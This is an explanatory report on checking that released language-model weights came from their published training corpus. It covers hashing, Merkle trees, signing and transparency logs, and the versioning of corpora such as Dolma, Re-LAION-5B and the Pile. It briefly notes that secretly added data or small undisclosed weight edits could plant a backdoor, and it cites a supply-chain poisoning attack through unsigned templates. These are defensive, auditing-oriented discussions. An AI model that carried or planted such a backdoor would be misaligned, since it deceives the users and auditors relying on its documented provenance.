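# Checking that released model weights came from the published training data

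## What has to be checked between a corpus and a set of weights

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Most of this training is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The corpus is a fixed version of that text, organised as a collection of documents. Many developers release the weights but not the corpus. A few release both, including the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, and Marin, a Stanford project that trains its models in public.

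Researchers use models released with their training data to trace a model's answers back to its training text, or to find out whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Both uses assume that the weights came from the published corpus. Evidence that they did is called a binding, and publication alone does not provide one. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a developer could present a false or partial training set without anyone being able to tell.

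### From web pages to weights

Developers process text heavily before training a model on it. For the Olmo 3 models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, odd symbols, internal repetition and language cut these to 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. With academic PDFs, code and a few smaller sources added, the pool came to about 9.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

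The team changed this pool before training on it. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the web text and repeated the best of it up to seven times. They included the code about three times. The resulting mix had 5.93 trillion tokens. So "the training data" might mean the crawl, the pool or the mix, and a claim about it is hard to check until the developer says which.

Next, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. A different tokeniser would produce different integers from the same text. The software then packs the integers into sequences of equal length, 8,192 tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to the institute's OLMo-core training software, describes the simplest method, which is to join all the documents end to end and cut at regular intervals. A document can then begin in one sequence and finish in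 another. According to OLMo-core's *numpy dataset* page, the software ignores the last stretch of a file if it is too short to fill a sequence. A run that used the published data as claimed can therefore skip some of its tokens.

The software also shuffles the sequences so that the model does not read long runs of similar text. NVIDIA's *datasets package* builds three lists (of documents, of samples and of the shuffled order) from settings that include the sequence length and a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Marin at first shuffled with a formula instead, sending position *x* to (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*, where *N* is the number of items and *a* shares no factor with *N* other than 1, so that every item comes up exactly once. The team later replaced the formula because it suspected that related text was staying bunched together.

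Training itself proceeds in steps. At each one the model takes a batch of sequences and assigns probabilities to every next token. A number called the loss measures how far those probabilities were from the real text. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss, and an optimiser makes a small move that way. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function:

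(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser's memory of earlier steps and d for the batch. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, used batches of 512 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that batch size, the whole mix would take about 1.4 million steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the order of the data affects the final weights, and one undeclared batch in the middle changes the result of every later step.

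During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *OLMo* (2024) documents the first Olmo release, which included more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and tools for looking up the data used at each step.

Real training runs are more complicated than this outline. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, stopped after 5.5 trillion of its 5.93 trillion tokens. The team then ran a further stage twice on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two resulting sets of weights, so no single pass through any corpus produced the final model. Ettinger and colleagues report all of this in their paper, and also note that the mixes they released are reconstructions of what the runs sampled. A check that assumed the simple outline would flag an honest release.

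### What a hash settles

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, changing even one bit gives an unrelated value, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. Someone who recorded a corpus's hash last year can therefore confirm that today's download is bit-for-bit identical. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single value at its root, extends this check to billions of separate documents.

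The sensitivity is useful. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) proposes deriving the shuffle's random seed from the hashes of all the documents, so that changing one bit of one document changes the whole training order.

A hash depends only on a file's bytes. When the publishers stripped identifying metadata from the model files in *PDE-OBS* (2026), a release of data and neural networks for physics problems, the files' hashes changed but the weights did not. They therefore had to publish a table matching old hashes to new. *PDE-OBS* also reports that 20,167 dataset files and 6,477 files in the model deposit matched their declared hashes. It does not report reproducing the results from the downloaded files, which it treats as a separate matter.

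For language models, checking files against their published hashes is separate from checking that the weights came from the published corpus. Suppose a developer trains on corpus A, publishes corpus B, and posts the hash of B next to the hash of the weights. Everyone who downloads the files will find that both hashes match. Neither hash can be computed from the other, and the hash of the weights would be the same whichever corpus was published with it.

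*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme that puts the data hashes and the model file's hash into one signed record, along with the code, random seeds and computing environment. A reader can then be sure who made the record and which model file it concerns, but still has to trust the signer's claim that the training run used that data.

Repeating the training and comparing the results is the obvious check, but it does not normally produce identical weights. Processors working in parallel add up long lists of rounded numbers in an order that can vary, and the order slightly changes the rounding. Every later step carries these small differences forward, so according to Choi and colleagues, no two runs return exactly the same final weights.

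Cost is another obstacle. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs (the processors used for training), and the team estimates that the whole model cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Few outsiders will spend that much to check another team's documentation.

### Three links

The question "did these weights come from this corpus?" breaks into three, and different evidence answers each.

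The *corpus link* is the match between the documents an outsider holds and the ones the developer published. It fails if someone has replaced a file, or if the dataset is a list of web addresses and the pages have changed since. Hashes are a good way to check this link if the developer published them in time.

The *order link* holds if the training run read the corpus in the stated order. This order includes how often the run repeated each document, how it cut the text into sequences and where it stopped. A developer can publish a perfect copy of the corpus and still be wrong about all of this.

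Checking the *training link* means determining whether training on the corpus in that order produced these weights, and whether anything else contributed. Ruling out other contributions is the difficult part. Signs that a model was trained on a given text are fairly easy to gather, because models fit recent training text more closely than text they have not seen. But *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, objects that such signs do not by themselves establish that the provider followed the declared process.

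Choi and colleagues use the name Proof-of-Training-Data for a protocol in which a prover (the developer who makes the claim) convinces a verifier (the outsider who checks it) of the training data behind a set of weights. They acknowledge that a check must take far less compute than the training did or nobody will run it, and that such a check will almost certainly miss a false corpus that differs from the true one in only a few documents. A pass on the training link will therefore usually show only that the weights came mostly from the stated corpus. That may be enough for a historian of the model, but it is not enough for someone worried about a hundred planted pages.

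### Error, tampering and lying

How strong the evidence must be depends on what one suspects.

The mildest case is an honest error. While training its 32-billion-weight model, Marin used a mathematics dataset that turned out to contain the test questions of GSM8K, a standard set of school-level problems. The team changed their preprocessing code to drop the offending file, but the training run read an old copy of the data that was still in the cluster's cache. Anyone relying on the corrected code would have concluded that the model was not trained on the test questions.

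The team noticed the leak only because the score was unusually low, about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The leaked questions were formatted differently from the usual test prompt, which seems to have hurt the model's performance. The team abandoned that run, returned to an earlier checkpoint and finished training the released model on cleaner data. If the leak had raised the score a little, as leaks are expected to, the team might well have released the model from that run with false documentation that everyone involved believed.

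Tampering by a third party means that someone other than the developer changes the data, the run or the files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) collects cases. In October 2024, the press reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run. Researchers had earlier found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which could have let a stranger upload files under someone else's name. In such cases the developer, like an outside checker, wants tampering to be detected and will gladly publish hashes and signatures. These protect the files only after signing. If sabotage happened earlier, the developer would sign the affected files without knowing it.

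A developer who lies is much harder to deal with, because the developer produces nearly all the evidence. Liu and Sharma assume a trainer who fully controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and can do anything except break the cryptography. Choi and colleagues assume a trainer who lies only when the chance of getting caught is low. That assumption makes spot checks worthwhile, and it seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose.

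The line between error and lying is not always clear. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to tempt even well-meaning developers into under-reporting how many unplanned changes they made to get a working model.

### Four false claims

The published account of the training data can be wrong in four ways. Below, D is the published corpus and D\* is the data actually used in training.

*Data left out.* D\* is only part of D. A developer might want credit for safety material that the model was never trained on. Since the outsider holds the omitted documents, they can test the model for signs of training on them. The test must allow for innocent gaps, such as discarded remainders and runs that stop early.

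*Data secretly added.* D\* contains all of D plus other data, such as test questions, restricted material, or text that plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). Marin's cached file was an unintended addition of this kind. Additions are harder to catch than omissions because an outsider cannot test for a document they do not suspect is there. Liu and Sharma raise this objection to statistical tests of training order, since a model trained on D in the right order can pass them even if it was also trained on other data in between.

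In *data substitution*, the developer replaces part of D with other text. The total amount of data still matches, which removes one of the few clues that text was added: extra training tends to move the weights further than expected. But Choi and colleagues observe that an outsider can now look for the missing part. How well that works depends on how much the developer swapped.

Even if the account of the training data is true, someone may have edited the weights after training. Editing is not suspicious in itself, and some edits are disclosed, such as the averaging of two Olmo 3 runs. But an undisclosed edit can matter even if it is very small. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small changes to the weights, which could insert a backdoor. Examining the corpus will not reveal such changes either, because the corpus played no part in them.

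## Hashing, signing and timestamping a corpus

An outsider can confirm that a copy of a corpus is the published one only if the developer has published hashes to compare it with. The developer first has to decide what to hash.

### Choosing what to hash

Publishers usually split a large corpus into shards, files of a convenient size that each hold many documents. A single hash for the whole corpus is the shortest record, but a mismatch shows only that something in several terabytes is different. With one hash per shard, the reader can find the bad file and download it again. Hashing every document separately shows which documents differ, and it still works if the publisher later moves documents between shards. It takes more space, though, since each SHA-256 value is 32 bytes.

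The publisher also has to choose a stage of processing.

| What the publisher hashes | What a match confirms | A harmless change that breaks the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw crawl files | The reader has the pages as the crawler saved them | Recompressing the files |
| Shards of cleaned text | The reader has the files as released | Recompressing them, or moving documents between shards |
| The text of each document | The reader has the same text | Saving the text in a different encoding |
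| Token files | The reader has the same integers | Using a new version of the tokeniser |

Hashes of the raw crawl help anyone rerunning the filters to check whether they produce the published text. They are little help in checking training, because developers throw most of a crawl away. A hash of the pool is similarly limited, because it doesn't show which mix was drawn from that pool. The most useful hashes for checking a model are those of the final mix, as both text and tokens, and of the tokeniser.

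MD5 is an older hash function that is still common. Researchers showed in 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, and an ordinary computer can now do this quickly. A publisher could therefore prepare two such files in advance, train on one and release the other. Nobody knows of such a pair for SHA-256. MD5 still catches damaged downloads and would stop a stranger from swapping a shard, because nobody has a practical way to find a second file that matches the hash of someone else's. Speed is little reason to choose MD5, since Meiklejohn and colleagues found that the disk, rather than the arithmetic, soon becomes the bottleneck when hashing large files.

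### Same text, different bytes

Compressing the same shard twice can produce two different files, because the popular gzip format can store a timestamp and a file name, and because different settings compress the data differently. The same text can also be stored as different bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the word "café" takes five bytes if the é is a single character and six if it is an e followed by a separate accent. In the older Latin-1 encoding it takes four. A reader sees the same word each time, but the three hashes are different. Token files can also change with the tokeniser's version, even if the text is identical byte for byte.

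The remedy is a canonical form, a fixed way of writing out the data before hashing it. For text, the rules might be to decompress the file, convert it to UTF-8, standardise accented letters and line endings, and leave out metadata. The publisher and the reader both apply the rules and hash the result. For tokens, the publisher has to identify the exact tokeniser, ideally by giving the tokeniser's hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that checks datasets and models as they load onto a GPU, hashes an image's pixel values instead of the stored file, so lossless recompression doesn't change the hash.

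Hashing a folder of files requires rules, such as the order in which to read the files. The signing software that Meiklejohn and colleagues released reads them in alphabetical order. It can also split large files into 1 GB chunks, hash each chunk and then hash the list of hashes. This is faster, but the final hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 of the same file, so a reader has to know which method the publisher used.

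The drawback of a canonical form is that a publisher can change anything its rules ignore without changing the hash. If the rules treat the two Unicode forms of é as equal, the hashes will match even though the tokeniser may turn them into different integers. It is therefore sensible to publish exact hashes of the shards as well as canonical hashes of the documents. If a shard's hash doesn't match but the hashes of all its documents do, probably only the packaging has changed.

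### The hash field in Croissant

Publishers can put these hashes in a manifest, a list of a dataset's files with their sizes, hashes and version. Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets, can serve as one. *Croissant* (2024) describes the format's integration with Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large dataset-sharing sites. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), from MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains the format, provides a sha256 field for each individual file. The field is optional, but MLCommons strongly recommends it for versioned datasets.

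The specification lists no hash field for a group of files described by a name pattern, such as every file ending in ".jpg". If the group sits inside one archive, the archive's hash covers it. But a publisher could describe a corpus of thousands of loose shards by a pattern and give no hashes.

For datasets that keep growing, MLCommons advises against hashing files that will still change and against raising the version number just because new data has arrived. This avoids pointless error messages, but it means two people with the same version may hold different data.

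The specification's own examples are a little careless with SHA-256 values, which are normally written with 64 characters. Several of the example values have 32, the length of an MD5 value, and one has 40, the length of a value from SHA-1, another old function for which researchers have built matching pairs. One archive appears twice with the same size and address, once with a 64-character value and once with the 40-character one. The documentation of the format's Python library, MLCommons' *Croissant*, lists an md5 field next to the sha256 field, and the 32-character values would belong there. A publisher who copied the examples' pattern would produce a manifest that fails any SHA-256 check, though nobody is likely to rely on the examples themselves.

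### A Merkle tree on eight documents

A list of hashes for four billion documents takes up about 128 GB, which is a lot to download to check one article. With a Merkle tree, the publisher can announce a single short value that anyone can use to check a document without downloading the whole list.

For example, a publisher with eight documents, D1 to D8, hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12. It does the same with the other pairs, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash remains, called the root.

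```
                     root
            /                   \
        h1234                   h5678
       /     \                 /     \
    h12       h34           h56       h78
   /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
  D1   D2   D3   D4       D5   D6   D7   D8
```

Suppose that D3 is a newspaper article and its author wants to know whether it is in the corpus. The publisher sends her three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. With these she can work her way up:

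1. She hashes her article to get h3.
2. She joins h3 and h4 and hashes them to get h34.
3. She joins h12 and h34 and hashes them to get h1234.
4. She joins h1234 and h5678 and hashes them to get the root.

If her result equals the published root, D3 is in the tree. The publisher could fake a proof for an article that was not there only by finding two different inputs with the same hash. The author does not need the other seven documents, but she needs the exact bytes the publisher hashed, which is another reason to agree on a canonical form.

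Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. For four billion documents, the proof needs about 32 hashes, or 1 KB. For the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 pool, it would need 34.

An ordinary Merkle tree provides no short proof that a document is absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by sorting the entries, so that each possible document can be in only one place. The publisher can then prove that a document is absent by showing that something else is in its place. For developers who keep their corpus secret, they also describe a version that scrambles the positions and mixes a random number into each hash, so that a proof reveals nothing about neighbouring documents.

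In their tests, building the structure for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They ran out of memory beyond that size but expect disk storage to allow billions of entries. If build time grew in proportion to the number of entries, building the structure for the Olmo 3 web pool would take a little over two and a half hours.

A proof of absence applies only to one exact string. A copy of an article with one comma changed has a different hash and belongs in a different place, so a developer could prove that the article was not in the corpus even though a near-copy was.

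Shuffling causes another practical problem, because the root of a Merkle tree depends on the order of the documents. Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash for datasets instead. It combines the documents' hashes by addition:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here h(Mᵢ) is a list of numbers computed from document i, and q is the value at which each number wraps around to zero. The total doesn't depend on the order of the documents, so the training software can add up the hashes as shuffled batches arrive and compare the result with the publisher's signed total at the end. In tests on small image and text datasets, this check ran up to 180 times faster on a GPU than a conventional one.

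Checking data as it loads could help an honest team. It might have caught the stale file in Marin's cache if someone had supplied the hash of the corrected data. But a run that stops partway through its data, as the larger Olmo 3 run did, never reaches the full total. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that whoever runs the check is honest, so an outsider would still have to trust the developer to report the result truthfully.

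### Who signed, when, and what everyone else saw

A hash does not protect against someone who can edit both the shard and the manifest. To guard against this, the publisher has to sign the manifest, or just the root of the tree, with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means someone holding the private key approved exactly those bytes.

Signing keys are hard to look after, and anyone who steals one can sign with it. Sigstore, a free service first built for open-source software, replaces them with keys that last only a few minutes. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the developer logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and the signing software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for 10 minutes, that links the public key to the developer's account. The developer signs the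 hash, after which the private key is no longer needed, and sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, which returns a Merkle proof that the entry is in the log.

The log doesn't record where a reader got the files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap, since the same package uploaded to two sites has identical signatures. This hardly matters for a corpus, because a copy with the right hash has the right contents whichever site it came from.

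The date has to come from someone other than the publisher, who could write any date in a manifest. It can come from a public log or from a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. Either one proves that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not when it was created, since a publisher can log an old file today.

A signature alone also leaves the publisher free to sign two manifests and show one to a regulator and the other to everyone else. A public log makes this risky. Its operator can add entries, but changing or deleting an old one changes the root of the log's Merkle tree. A reader who finds a manifest in the log knows that everyone else can find it too. If the publisher logs two manifests for one release, both are visible, but someone has to check the log to notice. Meiklejohn and colleagues model their proposal on the public logs of website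 certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. Those logs let website owners discover bad certificates but do not prevent them.

The log's operator might also cheat. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) guarantees protection against tampering only if the roots are kept and exported. If only the operator had the old roots, the operator could rewrite the log and compute a new root. The usual solution is to have independent witnesses check that each new root extends the last and sign it. When Sigstore announced a redesigned Rekor in April 2025, it listed built-in support for witnesses as still to be implemented. The new version became generally available that October.

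The same arrangement would suit web-scale datasets, which many people download from maintainers they have never dealt with. The maintainers would log the root of every release, and download tools would reject any copy whose root was missing from the log. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the logged entries would also need hashes, which some image datasets already publish, of the content at those addresses. *Atlas* (2025) extends the idea to a log of signed records for each stage of a model's production, including changes to the dataset during processing and to the weights during training.

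### What signing costs and who does it

Hashing takes up almost all the time needed for signing. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to hash and sign the 30 GB of files for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models. The largest model in that family, with 2,276 GB of files, took 32 minutes. The signature and the log entry accounted for less than a second of that, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. Hashing slowed sharply once the files no longer fit in the machine's memory, as would happen with any large corpus. At the slower speed, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix, stored at four bytes each, would take between five and six hours, which is trivial compared with the training itself.

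Adoption has nevertheless been slow, at least until recently. Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The newer approach is a common format that puts the hashes of all the files in one manifest under one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, published for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

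Signatures should cover the whole release, but common practice is to sign only part of it, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the unsigned templates and metadata. Signing and checking the whole bundle would have prevented it. For a corpus, the bundle should include the shards, the tokeniser and the list of mixing proportions.

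NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle tried out automatic signing during upload, with each signature tied to the uploader's Kaggle account, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as further adopters, and Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview.

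All of this concerns models. The format can already include datasets, but in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 interview, the head of the working group, Mihai Maruseac, still described signing datasets as a plan. The software treats a model as a folder of files, so according to Maruseac it could sign a dataset with little more than a changed label.

Maruseac also wants each model to come with signed statements about its origin, including which dataset it was trained on. The group's first idea was to put all the statements about a model in one file, one per line, but Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line. A reader would still see valid signatures on the remaining lines.

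### Commitments made too late

A matching hash does not show whether the data is good. A corpus that contains leaked test questions has as valid a hash as a clean one.

A hash can also be signed, logged and correctly dated even if no model was trained on the corpus it describes. After training, a developer can assemble a different corpus that omits potentially embarrassing material, and log the root of its Merkle tree as a commitment to the training data. Every proof of inclusion or absence will then verify, but against the wrong corpus. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs in their own scheme are meaningful only once there is good reason to believe that the commitment describes the data used. They suggest having a trusted party, such as a regulator, examine evidence of the training, or computing the commitment inside secure hardware during the training run.

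A log entry older than the training run helps somewhat, because the developer cannot have tailored the corpus to the finished model or to later criticism. The developer could still train on something else, or log commitments to several corpora and reveal only the most convenient one. Anyone checking the log could detect the multiple commitments if they all came from one account, but a developer could use several accounts.

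Committing early is also awkward for honest teams, which may change their data partway through training, as Marin did. The Olmo 3 team could not have logged the hashes of its released mixes in advance, because those mixes are reconstructions. A more realistic rule would require developers to log each change to the data before the first training step that uses it. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the shuffle's seed from the documents' hashes. This would give developers a reason to follow such a rule, because they could not work out the training order until they had fixed the corpus.

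## Versions, deletions and corrections in released corpora

A commitment fixes one version of a corpus, but publishers keep changing their corpora after release by adding sources, repairing filters and removing documents they are no longer allowed to distribute. Someone checking a model needs to know which version the developer trained it on, and that version must still exist.

### Version control for terabytes

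Programmers track changes to source code with Git. Each time someone saves the state of a project, Git creates a commit identified by a hash that covers every file in the project and the previous commit's identifier. But Git normally copies a project's whole history to every user, which is impractical for a corpus of several terabytes.

Git LFS (Large File Storage) keeps large files on a separate server and puts a small pointer file in Git in place of each one. Under the Git LFS specification, each pointer must contain the file's size and SHA-256 hash. Because the commit identifier depends on these pointers, it fixes the contents of every file. A reader can also download only the pointers and use them as a manifest. Most Git repositories still compute commit identifiers with the weaker SHA-1, so it is safer to record the SHA-256 values as well.

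Git LFS stores a complete new copy of a file whenever anything in it changes. Hugging Face bought XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. The new system, Xet, cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes how Xet slides a small hash function along the file and cuts wherever the result matches a certain pattern. Each cut therefore depends only on the nearby bytes, and an insertion normally changes only the chunk it falls in. If Xet cut at regular intervals, one inserted word would shift every later cut and make all the following chunks look new. A 20 GB file has about 312,500 chunks, of which a small correction might replace one or two. Compressed shards probably benefit much less, because a small edit can change most of the compressed bytes after it.

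Xet's pointers keep the SHA-256 of the whole file and add a second hash for finding the file in Xet's storage. The draft specification, IETF's *XET* (2025), uses BLAKE3, a newer function, for the second hash by default.

DVC (Data Version Control) also works alongside Git, but according to its documentation, its pointer files support only MD5 hashes. For some files in cloud storage, the pointer files instead record an ETag, an identifier that the storage server assigns and that is not necessarily a hash of the contents. The company behind lakeFS, a rival tool, took over DVC in November 2025 (lakeFS, 2025).

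lakeFS adds commits and branches to ordinary cloud storage. Its documentation describes a two-layer Merkle tree, in which the software groups the records of files into ranges, hashes each range, and then hashes the list of ranges. Changing one file in a billion means rewriting one range and the list. The weakness is in data that lakeFS imports without copying. If someone overwrites the original file, the software returns the new contents with the old metadata, according to an older version of the import guide. The current guide warns only that such changes "may cause inconsistencies". The commit identifier would stay the same while the data changed.

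| Tool | What a commit fixes | Hash of each file | How the data can still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git LFS | The bytes of every file | SHA-256 | Only with a new commit |
| Hugging Face (Xet) | The bytes of every file | SHA-256, plus a Xet hash | Only with a new commit |
| DVC | The bytes of every file, as far as MD5 can be trusted | MD5, or an ETag for some cloud files | The publisher prepares two files with the same MD5 |
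| lakeFS | The contents of the whole repository | Depends on the storage | Someone overwrites an imported original |

All four let people refer to data by a branch name, such as "main", which moves to the newest commit every time someone adds one. A paper that cites "main" therefore cites whatever is there when the reader looks. DVC's files record the name the user asked for, which may be a branch, in `rev` and the exact commit it pointed to at the time in `rev_lock`.

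Pinning a commit does not preserve the data. A maintainer can delete the stored files or rewrite the history, and lakeFS has a cleanup function that permanently removes old objects. After that, the commit identifier is useful only to someone who kept a copy of the data.

### The six versions of Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the Dolma corpus for its first Olmo models. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *Dolma*, lists six versions.

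| Version | Released | Compressed size | Model trained on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | August 2023 | 6.0 TB | None listed |
| v1.5 | October 2023 | 6.4 TB | OLMo-1B |
| v1.5-sample | October 2023 | 2.9 TB | OLMo-7B |
| v1.6 | January 2024 | 5.4 TB | None listed |
| v1.6-sample | January 2024 | 16.4 GB | None listed |
| v1.7 | April 2024 | 4.5 TB | OLMo-7B-v1.7 |

"OLMo was trained on Dolma" can refer to three models, each trained on a different version of the corpus. The 1B model's version had roughly 3 trillion tokens, and the first 7B model's had 1.9 trillion. For v1.6, Ai2 removed some documents that were very short or very repetitive. For v1.7, it made larger changes, applying stricter quality filters, removing near-copies, and adding sources that included arXiv papers, StackExchange questions and answers, and a second large web corpus.

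Even the right version does not exactly match the data used in training. Ai2 reports using half of v1.7's Common Crawl text and half of C4 (an older web corpus), Wikipedia twice, and everything else once. Those proportions of the token counts on the same page add up to about 1,645 billion tokens, but Ai2 gives the total as 1,715 billion. The difference is about half of C4, so perhaps the run used all of it. A hash of v1.7 cannot show how much of C4 was used, because the files are the same either way.

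Ai2 does not seem to have published such a hash with the dataset. Its Hugging Face repository, *dolma*, is 1.39 MB and contains a loading script, documentation and lists of the web addresses where the shards are stored. A commit there pins the lists but not the text, so Ai2 could replace a shard at its old address without changing the commit. The repository has no file of hashes at the top level. The lists presumably contain only addresses, because the download command that Ai2 recommends passes every entry straight to a download program.

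Ai2 invites people to report documents that contain their personal data, through a form linked from the dataset's page. It does not say on the page how many documents it has removed, or whether a removal affects all six versions. If two people downloaded v1.7 a year apart and found a difference, they could not tell from the published record whether Ai2 had removed a document on request, a disk had failed or someone had tampered with a file.

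### A loading script that stopped working

Ai2 instructs users to load Dolma with `datasets`, Hugging Face's library for reading datasets. The library used to run a script in the Dolma repository that specified where the files were and how to read them. Version 4.0.0 dropped support for such scripts, so Ai2's instructions now fail. Oumi (2025), a toolkit for training models, warns its users about this and tells them to stay on an older version of the library.

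Users of other datasets have met the same problem. In a forum thread titled *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user reported an error about unsupported scripts when loading a small language dataset. People who replied suggested going back to version 3.6.0 or using a copy that another user had converted.

None of this changed Dolma's text, which people can still download using the URL lists and read with other software. But anyone who uses a converted copy would need canonical hashes to confirm that its text matches the original.

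While the old script still worked, it loaded a default version of the corpus unless the user asked for a particular one. The default became v1.7 in April 2024, so the same line of code must have loaded a different version in March. A researcher who saved the code but not the date they ran it may no longer know which version they used.

### How Ai2 released Dolma 3

For OLMo 2, Ai2 replaced version numbers with names that include a date. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists olmo-mix-1124 as the pretraining data and dolmino-mix-1124 as the data for the next stage, both dated November 2024. The Olmo 3 corpora are named the same way.

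The repository for the Olmo 3 pool, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, clearly improves on the old one because it holds the text of the web pages and academic PDFs. Hugging Face's storage should provide a SHA-256 value for each shard. But Ai2 links to other repositories for code, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia, without naming a revision. These sources make up 2% of the pool's tokens but about 10% of the mix, because the team repeated much of the code and mathematics. The Wikipedia link leads back to Dolma v1.7 and its address lists.

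Ai2 published the mix separately, and it is the better starting point for checking a model. Ettinger and colleagues say that their reconstruction of the mix contains all the tokens used in training, and that they count a document as included if it contributed at least one token. They describe the documents as unique, but they report 9.10 million arXiv documents in the mix and only 3.95 million in the pool, so they evidently count repeated copies separately. Anyone removing a paper from the mix would have to find every copy.

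Sources also disagree about which mix belongs to which model. The pool's page directs readers to the 6-trillion-token mix for both sizes of Olmo 3, but the *OLMo* entry in the European Open Source AI Index lists a separate 5.5-trillion-token mix for the 32B model. A mirror of that mix's own page, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Mix (5.5T)*, agrees with the index but has a notice that the full dataset was still to come. The smaller figure fits the team's report that the 32B run stopped early. A reader who followed the pool's page would test the 32B model for hundreds of billions of tokens it was not trained on, and might wrongly conclude that Ai2 had overstated its training data.

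### Re-LAION-5B

So far the old versions have stayed available, at least in principle. Sometimes the publisher has to withdraw one.

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, took it down and asked everyone to delete or clean their copies. In August 2024, LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed (LAION, 2024).

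LAION found the links by comparing image hashes, without opening any of the links. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 so that nobody could slip altered images into the dataset. It compared them with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. The three sources produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, which add up to more than the 2,236 links found, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION estimates that over half of the links were already dead.

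People who had built datasets from the old LAION-5B list could update them by comparing it with the new list and deleting whatever was missing. The missing links might have served as a directory of illegal images, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other links. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries and a stricter version about 176 million, chosen mainly with an automatic score for unsafe content.

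This was a sensible way to protect the victims, but it makes the change hard to audit. Removing 176 million from 5.8 billion leaves about 5.62 billion, but LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167. Rounding could explain about half of the nearly 100 million difference, and LAION does not explain the rest in its announcement. LAION also states that everything in the new list was in the old one, but only someone who still has the old list can check this.

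### Books3 and the Pile

Copyright complaints can cause much larger deletions. At the end of 2020, the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, about 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Roughly an eighth of it was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site. In August 2023, the archive that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

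EleutherAI trained several models on the Pile, including Pythia, a family meant for studying how training works. Their weights are still available, but an outsider can no longer lawfully get the whole corpus from its original host. Other people have published versions with the copyrighted sources removed. Each of the Pile's main files mixed documents from all the sources, so removing those sources changes every file's hash, and only hashes of individual documents would still match.

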